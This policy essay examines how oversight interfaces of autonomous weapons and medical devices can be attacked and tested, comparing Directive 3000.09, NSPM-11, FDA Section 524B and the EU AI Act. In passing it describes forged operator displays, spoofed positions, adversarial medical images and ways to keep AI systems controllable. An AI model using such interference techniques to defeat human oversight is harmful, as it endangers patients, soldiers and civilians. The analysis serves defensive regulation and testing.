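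The office adds a review that is independent of the people who want the weapon. Under the department's rules on autonomous weapons, it approves the operational test plans of major programs, sets the standards for retesting, and judges whether testing has taken enemy action into account. Half as many people can do this work only if much of what they did before was unnecessary, or if they now examine fewer weapons or examine them less closely. The cuts alone don't prove that testing has got worse. Better evidence would be the number of programs that still get an independent review and the number of known flaws that remain when a weapon enters service.

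### Treating a patient whose device has been hacked

A hospital can't learn from usability tests or searches for software flaws whether its staff would recognise an attack. Christian Dameff, Jeffrey Tully and colleagues tried to find out by staging three emergencies with simulated patients whose illness came from a compromised medical device. They based the attacks on weaknesses that security researchers had already documented, and published the work in 2019 as *Clinical Cybersecurity Training Through Novel High-Fidelity Simulations*.

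None of the clinicians recognised the device as the cause of the symptoms. This is understandable, because doctors learn to explain symptoms by disease, injury and drugs, and those explanations are nearly always right. The exercises show that capable people can completely overlook such an attack, but they were designed for teaching, and three scenarios are too few to estimate how often clinicians would miss one in a real hospital.

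A maker could turn the exercise into a proper test of a pump. Fifteen nurses each look after a simulated patient, and during each session the testers change the drug concentration stored in the pump. They record whether the nurse notices, how long it takes and what she does next. If 12 of the 15 miss the change, the true share of nurses who would miss it could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%, but even 52% would mean the design has failed. A small test is more useful here than in the search for rare errors because the testers cause the dangerous event in every session. If all 15 nurses notice, the share who would miss this attack could still be as high as 18%, and other attacks remain untested.

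The nurses must not know in advance what the test is about. In the experiment with altered CT scans, a warning helped radiologists spot fake tumours, but nurses facing a real attack will not get one. Some sessions should also involve no attack, so that the testers can count false suspicions, since a nurse who switches off a working pump can harm her patient too.

A team can test some parts separately. An engineer can confirm, without recruiting any nurses, that a pump rejects a forged command, and a designer can check the size of the digits without an attacker. Doing this early avoids wasting everyone's time on a joint test, with both nurses and attackers, of a pump that has obvious flaws.

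The finished interface needs at least one test in which ordinary users do their usual work while somebody attacks the system, because a change made for security often affects usability and vice versa. Soldiers had to type long passwords on the Army's tablet while wearing combat gloves, and the single login that replaced the passwords made losing an unlocked tablet more dangerous. Separate tests would have favored the long passwords for security and the single login for usability. The best argument for a combined test is the case of the operators who ignored the red light, even though the alarm worked and they could read it.

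### Speed against assurance

Testing takes time, which delays better devices for patients and better defences for soldiers. The Pentagon is trying to reduce this delay, including through two measures from September 2026.

The Department of War's instruction on software, *DoWI 8430.01* (2026), took effect on 8 September. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The instruction encourages frequent releases, automated tests and the use of AI to write code. But a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, points out that developers remain fully accountable for code they produce with AI. They must treat it as "unverified input" and test it as they would code written by hand.

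The requirement is sensible, but a code reviewer, like the pharmacist who checks a program's recommendations, may trust the AI too much or have too many changes to read. There is some evidence that reviewers do reject AI-generated code. In GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*, Leroy Mrozowski, who leads software modernisation at a Navy weapons centre in Dahlgren, says teams there reject about 70% of it before it goes into use.

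A high rejection rate is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the accepted code is safe. If an AI proposes 1,000 changes, 40 of which contain a dangerous fault, and the reviewers reject 700, any number of those 40 could still be among the 300 they accept.

| How reviewers choose | Dangerous changes rejected | Dangerous changes accepted | Share of accepted changes that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
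| They look for danger and usually find it | 38 | 2 | 0.7% |
| They reject for reasons unrelated to danger, such as style | 28 | 12 | 4% |

In the second row, the reviewers have discarded 70% of the code, and the rest is no safer than before. Planting faults in the code, like the test cases planted for medical reviewers, would show which of the two cases applies.

Somebody also has to decide which changes are critical to safety. A new encryption routine obviously is, but for an oversight interface, so should be any change to what the operator sees or presses during a critical task. Even a seemingly cosmetic change, such as moving two numbers closer together on a screen, can cause errors. A layout like that led the tired nurse in the earlier example to type 50 into the wrong field.

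Frequent releases also make user testing difficult, because it can't be repeated after every change the way automated tests can. If a maker updated a pump's screens every week and validated each version with 15 nurses, it would need 780 sessions a year. It is more practical to release most software continuously but change the critical screens only a few times a year, with a new user test each time.

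The other measure is a memo on weapons against small drones, which Hegseth signed on 28 September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that officials must treat delay as an operational risk and shorten the approval for connecting tested systems to military networks from months to days or weeks. According to ExecutiveGov, the armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals while the remaining paperwork is completed.

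Much of this is reasonable. Drones do fly over American bases, and a base that waits a year for a weapon is unprotected for that year. Repeating a review with the same method mostly misses the same problems. The department also insists that the memo does not authorise compromises to the safety of the public or service members, in a press release carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

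The risk lies in how officials apply it. A mistake in a review that all the services share affects all of them, so officials would do well to use some of the time saved for one additional test of a different kind, such as an attack on the operator's display.

The meaning of "material change" matters just as much, because officials who look only at the weapon may overlook a new enemy tactic that makes the old review out of date. They also have an incentive to approve requests, since anyone who rejects one must send a signed explanation to the task force in charge of counter-drone work. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a version dated 5 November has officials record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The corrections concern which lawyers handle the legal reviews. Requiring an equally short signed explanation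 for each approval, stating which risks remain, would balance the incentives with little extra work.

An incident in February 2026 shows which tests are worth keeping. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* recounts how American border officers at Fort Bliss in Texas fired a laser borrowed from the Pentagon at metallic party balloons they had mistaken for drug-cartel drones. Nobody had coordinated the shot with aviation authorities, who then temporarily closed the airspace around El Paso's airport.

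Repeating the laser's safety review would probably not have prevented this, because the laser worked. The officers misidentified what they saw, and the agencies did not talk to each other. An operational test with the same officers, a few balloons among the drones and a real telephone line to air traffic control would have had a better chance of exposing both problems. If a base needs the weapon before such a test can be run, its interim approval could require a second sensor to confirm the target before firing, and could expire on a fixed date unless the test has taken place.

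## What weapons policy and medical device law require

The rules that determine whether anyone must run such tests, or build the safeguards they examine, differ for weapons and medical devices. An internal directive of the Department of Defense governs American weapons, and the department itself buys, uses and reviews them. Medical device laws require a company to satisfy an outside body before it can sell a device.

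### What Directive 3000.09 asks of an interface

The general aim of the 2023 directive is to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense adds more specific duties for the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons:

- Designers must include anti-tamper mechanisms, cybersecurity and suitable controls, in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could do.
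- Trained operators must be able to understand the interface easily. For example, it can show which actions they have to take and which the system will take by itself.
- The interface must give "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- The relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and its data sources.
- A weapon that can't keep to its operators' limits must end the engagement or get more input, as described earlier for lost links.

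These duties apply to both the information path and the command path, but only in general terms. For example, a control station could correctly show a full battery and an armed weapon while the target label on its map is forged. The cybersecurity duty should cover the forged label, but the directive refers to other Pentagon documents for details. It doesn't mention message authentication, freshness or a trusted path, and it sets no maximum time for a stop command to take effect.

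The wording is vague because it has to cover both a ship's guns and a small drone. A rule such as "stop within two seconds" would be too strict for some weapons and too lax for others. But the vague wording leaves each program office to decide what is "appropriate", so two offices can reach different answers for similar weapons.

The rule on ending an engagement also depends on what the weapon can detect. Suppose an operator confines a drone to an area five kilometres across, and an enemy's false position signal shifts its calculated position by eight kilometres. The drone may leave the area while its software still places it inside, so the software would not trigger a stop or a request to the operator. The rule protects against manipulation only if the weapon has a second way to check its position.

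### What changed from the 2012 version

The Department of Defense first issued the directive in November 2012. Several changes made in 2023 affect the interface.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on system status | "Traceable" | "Transparent" |
| Who does what | Not mentioned | The interface should make clear what the operator does and what the system does |
| Outsiders | Loss of control to unauthorized parties | Any interference by unauthorized parties |
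| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Lost link | A specific rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms | No specific rule |
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that the weapon works as intended | To give "sufficient confidence" that it does |

The change from loss of control to interference is an improvement, because someone who jams a link or falsifies a display may cause a weapon to hit the wrong target without taking control of it. "Sufficient confidence" is weaker than "ensure" but more realistic, since no affordable number of trials can guarantee how a weapon will behave.

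"Traceable" was arguably a better word for feedback than "transparent", because someone can follow traceable feedback back to its source, while "transparent" may mean only that the operator can see it. The 2023 requirement for auditable data sources partly compensates, but an audit usually comes too late to help an operator decide whether to fire.

The most significant omission from the 2023 text is the lost-link rule. In 2012, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform had to be designed so that, if communications failed, it would not attack any target that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. A semi-autonomous weapon now avoids senior review if it has no mode in which it is "intended" to act autonomously. A weapon deliberately built to choose its own targets when the link fails would therefore still need review, as it would have in 2012. But under the 2012 rule, designers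 also had to consider what the weapon would do by accident when someone jammed it, which the 2023 text leaves to the general duties on robustness and testing.

### Senior review, its exemptions and its waiver

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

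The first review looks mainly at designs and plans, and the second at results. Before a weapon enters service, the officials must verify that trained operators can understand the interface and that the anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures are in place. They must also check that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs and use. Tests must have shown that staff can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast reprogramming also helps against an enemy who changes tactics, but it makes the weapon a better target for attackers unless it accepts only signed updates.

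Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
2. supervised weapons that defend bases, or platforms with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles;
3. supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles against objects;
4. autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming them.

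The third exemption was added after 2012, and the second now also covers networked defences, in which the weapon may be far from what it protects. Patriot, a ship's missile defences and a drone that needs approval for each strike would probably be exempt if the Pentagon introduced them today. Exempt weapons must still meet the interface duties and undergo testing and a legal review, and officials must record why the exemption applies. But the three senior officials don't have to check any of this.

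The directive forbids commanders to modify an exempt weapon so that it no longer fits its exemption, unless they get specific approval. An intruder can ignore this rule, so if a drone is exempt only because a software setting makes it wait for human approval, that setting needs especially strong tamper protection.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. A weapon that skips this review still needs understandable controls and protection against tampering, but the senior officials need not have verified them. The 2012 directive expressly barred waiving the legal review. The 2023 version has no such exception in its waiver provision, although the armed services have a separate duty to carry out legal reviews, which the provision doesn't mention. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver.

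### The revision that the White House ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, set a 90-day deadline that passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon had apparently not published an updated directive by early December.

The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also to test their AI rigorously and make sure it is reliable, robust and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An oversight interface has nearly the same purpose, but the definition doesn't require a person to do the monitoring or specify how quickly the correction must work.

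The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts "or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract alone can't guarantee this. If a supplier holds the only key that signs updates for a targeting program, it can still alter the program, whatever it has promised. Requiring a second signature from the government on every update would prevent the supplier from doing this alone, but would also slow repairs.

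This part of the memorandum is mainly about keeping systems running. Operators also need protection against attacks that stop them from switching a system off. The general controllability requirement covers this protection, but a revised directive could usefully state it explicitly.

Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the short deadline in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 12 June. He feared that a hasty revision would weaken reviews and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary, rather than disabling an American weapon, could trick it into killing an ally's soldiers or civilians so that the ally closes its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent this and whether it had assessed the risk.

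The danger is plausible, since one spectacular error would be enough. But the memorandum doesn't order the Pentagon to drop any particular safeguard, so the letter shows only that the revision could do harm. The deadline also seems to have had less effect than he feared, at least in public.

Gallego also asked about targeting recommendations from decision-support software. The directive covers only weapon systems, so a program used at a headquarters just to recommend targets may fall outside it, even if officers approve nearly everything it suggests. The boundary is unclear because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that cues targets to operators.

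Bloomberg reported that, under a military targeting doctrine approved in April 2026, AI is expected to start actions while people monitor them. This is a human-on-the-loop arrangement, so for those actions the stop control and the time available to use it would matter more than approval. Doctrine guides how commanders plan and fight, but does not by itself exempt a weapon from the directive.

The Pentagon is also creating a command for drones and other autonomous systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The milestones she lists concern its commander, military careers and legal powers. If the directive has not been revised by then, the command will have to work under the 2023 text.

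The executive branch can reinterpret, waive or revise a directive without Congress's approval, as an expert quoted by Small Wars Journal warns. The expert adds that a revision can be made "quietly", but a law passed in December 2023 makes that harder by requiring the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing this directive. In June 2026 a Senate committee went further. Its draft of the annual defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If that became law, the Pentagon could no longer drop the phrase by itself, though it would still have much freedom to decide what "appropriate" means.

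### Human judgment or human control

Other countries and campaign groups often prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. American diplomats have resisted it, arguing that the right degree of human involvement depends on the weapon and the situation, and that a machine can sometimes carry out a commander's intention more accurately than a person steering by hand.

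Suppose a commander switches on a ship's automatic defences for 20 minutes in waters closed to civilian traffic. She knows how the system performed in tests and what it may fire at. On the American view, her decision to switch it on may be enough human judgment. Many supporters of meaningful control would also ask whether someone can follow each engagement and stop it in time.

Supporters of "meaningful human control" and supporters of "appropriate levels of human judgment" can each point to a weakness in the other's phrase. An operator who approves 40 strikes an hour controls each one but may exercise almost no judgment, while a commander who judged carefully at noon may have no control by one o'clock, when the situation has changed. "Appropriate" is so flexible that people can claim almost any arrangement meets it, and "meaningful" is not much more precise.

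For interface security, it matters whether either standard covers a person who has false information. The commander above might judge carefully and have a working stop button while a forged display hides a passenger ship. Article 36's account of meaningful control handles this better because it lists accurate information for the user among its elements. The Pentagon's phrase doesn't include accurate information, though its directive partly covers the problem through separate duties on cybersecurity and data sources.

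### The treaty talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its seventh review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a promise to develop new rules within two years. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. All 128 parties have to agree, so any one of them can block a decision.

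Some delegations rejected the verb "negotiate", so the UN conference agreed to "develop" an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of government experts will write the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief as saying the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrictions on all others.

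The talks have so far produced little on interface security. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, including one that countries developing such weapons should consider physical security and protection against hacking and "data spoofing". This principle is not binding, and a country could follow it without adopting any protection. Later working drafts focus on human judgment and control, limits on targets, time and area, and people's ability to intervene. None specifies how a weapon should authenticate a command or prove that a display is genuine.

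A treaty could require that operators have accurate, current information and a stop control that works when an enemy interferes. Otherwise, a country could meet a requirement for human control with a screen and a button that an enemy can easily falsify or block. The treaty probably shouldn't specify technical details such as the length of an authentication tag, because methods change and other countries could hardly inspect the software.

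### Section 524B and the FDA's guidance

In the United States, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to "cyber devices" since March 2023. These are medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the ability to connect to the internet broadly, so a Bluetooth or USB connection can be enough.

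A company that wants to sell a networked infusion pump must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a way for outside researchers to report them. It must have processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the pump and related systems are secure. It must release patches on a regular schedule, and must release them as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. It must also supply a software bill of materials, which lists the pump's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

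When someone finds a flaw in a component that many products share, the manufacturer can use the list to check at once whether its pump contains that component. The list would not have revealed the internet addresses that Contec and Edan put in their monitors' documentation or settings, since an address is not a component.

The FDA's guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, explains what evidence the agency expects from manufacturers. They should describe how attackers might reach the device, what each attack could do to patients and which safeguards prevent it. They should show separately whether one attack could harm many patients at once. They should also report the results of security tests, including testers' attempts to break in. Manufacturers should judge a weakness by how easily someone could exploit it, not by how often it has been exploited in the past.

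The safeguards in the guidance include authentication, authorisation, signed software, logs and recovery after an attack. The guidance is not binding, so a company may use another method if it can show that the method meets the law. The FDA can refuse to clear a device that doesn't comply with the statute.

This system has two large gaps. First, Section 524B does not apply to devices that companies submitted before it took effect, unless they later make a change that needs a new submission. Senator Cotton's request for a review of devices cleared before 2023 is aimed at this gap. Second, the FDA mostly reviews the company's evidence and doesn't attack the pump itself, nor does it generally ask for a single test that includes both nurses and attackers.

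### Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses the oversight interface more directly than either American system. It classifies AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment under European medical device law, as most diagnostic software does.

Article 14 requires the maker to design such a system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe state. On a ventilator, a safe state can mean switching to a backup instead of stopping.

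Under Article 14, overseers should also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Few laws mention this bias, but the trial in Pakistan with doctors trained to use AI suggests that awareness is a weak remedy.

Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must resist outsiders' attempts to change its use, output or performance. The article specifically mentions corrupted training data and inputs designed to make a model fail, which would include the altered medical images described earlier. Articles 14 and 15 complement each other, since a person can't oversee a program whose output an attacker controls. But neither sets a required level of resistance, so a lot will depend on technical standards.

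These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply in August 2027, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices into a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly. European device law already requires secure software and protection against unauthorised access.

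The Act excludes AI that is sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An image-recognition program could therefore be subject to Articles 14 and 15 in a hospital scanner but not in an army drone. If a company later sold the drone's software for civilian use, the Act would cover that version, but the two articles would apply only if the new use counted as high-risk.

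### Who has to prove what

| | American weapons | American medical devices | Medical AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must show what | The armed service shows that design, tests and training meet the directive | The company shows that the device is safe, effective and reasonably secure | The company shows that the device meets device law and, from August 2028, Articles 14 and 15 |
| To whom | Three senior officials, unless the weapon is exempt or has a waiver | The FDA | An independent assessment organisation approved by a government |
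| When | Before development and before use | Before sale | Before sale |
| What the public sees | The directive, but few details of individual reviews | Clearance summaries, recalls, warning letters and injury reports | Some summaries and safety notices |
| After a failure | Internal investigation, repair and possible discipline | Mandatory reports, recall, import bans and court action | Mandatory reports, withdrawal from sale and fines |

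The rules for weapons and medical devices differ most in who does the checking. The FDA does not buy pumps and gains nothing when one reaches hospitals sooner. The Pentagon's reviewers belong to the organisation that wants the weapon. They have a strong interest in weapons that work, because a faulty one can kill their own soldiers, but they are also under pressure to deliver weapons quickly. A 2024 law also requires reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

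The two fields also differ in how easily injured people can sue. A patient harmed by a faulty pump can often sue the manufacturer, although American courts have blocked many claims about devices that went through the FDA's strictest approval route. American soldiers generally can't sue the government for injuries connected with their service, and a contractor may escape liability if it built what the government specified and warned of the dangers it knew about. Foreign civilians hurt in combat are even less likely to succeed in an American court. Weapons makers therefore have less to fear from lawsuits, which makes the review before use more important.

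### Should weapons copy the medical model?

Medical device law is more specific and more public than weapons policy, which is an argument for weapons policy to follow it. The three main objections are secrecy, urgency and an active enemy, but these rule out less than their supporters claim.

Keeping a weapon's unrepaired flaws from enemies is a good reason not to publish them, but not a reason to avoid outside review. The FDA reviews companies' security files while keeping much of their contents confidential. Similarly, reviewers with security clearances could examine a weapon's complete file and report to Congress in secret. The public could still learn how many weapons had been reviewed, how many had received waivers and how many serious flaws remained. GAO's 2018 report on weapon cybersecurity did something similar by describing testers' findings without naming the weapons.

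The argument from urgency is stronger, because people can die during a delay. Suppose a new defence against drones would save two lives a year, and an outside review takes 90 days. Waiting for the review would lead to about 0.5 deaths. If the review has a 10% chance of finding and preventing a flaw that would kill ten people, it saves one life on average, so waiting is better. In a war where the weapon would save ten lives a year, the same delay would lead to about 2.5 deaths, so immediate use is better. These numbers are invented, and officials will rarely know the real ones, but the right choice clearly depends on the situation.

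In a declared emergency, the FDA can also authorise a medical device on less evidence than usual, as it did with ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. The authorisation lasts only as long as the emergency declaration, and the FDA can revoke it earlier. The Pentagon could copy this time limit by giving each waiver an expiry date and requiring the waived review before renewal. In the example, the army would use the weapon from the first day and complete the review within 90 days.

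The medical model has some use for weapons, but it is insufficient because weapons have active enemies. A pump's maker can usually plan for new flaws to be discovered slowly, whereas a weapon's enemies study it every day and may save a successful trick for a major battle. The directive goes further than medical law here by requiring tests against adaptive adversaries. It also requires a new senior review for a modified version of an approved weapon if the countermeasures expected from the enemy have changed enough to take it outside the original approval.

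Some medical device practices would also work badly on a battlefield. Regularly scheduled patches suit a hospital, but an army may need a patch within hours, or may have to delay one because a drone is in flight. A complete component list would help the army find shared flaws, but it would help an enemy who stole it just as much. The list is probably still worth having, because a capable enemy can often identify the components of a captured weapon, while a defender without a list has to search every system by hand.

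The hardest part of the medical model to copy is independent research, which is not written into any statute. Researchers can buy a patient monitor or an old defibrillator, take it apart and publish what they find, which is how several of the weaknesses described earlier came to light. They cannot legally buy a Patriot battery, so if the Pentagon wants a comparable check, it has to give independent testers access, time and permission to report unfavorable findings to someone outside the program. The 2025 cuts to its operational testing office make that harder.
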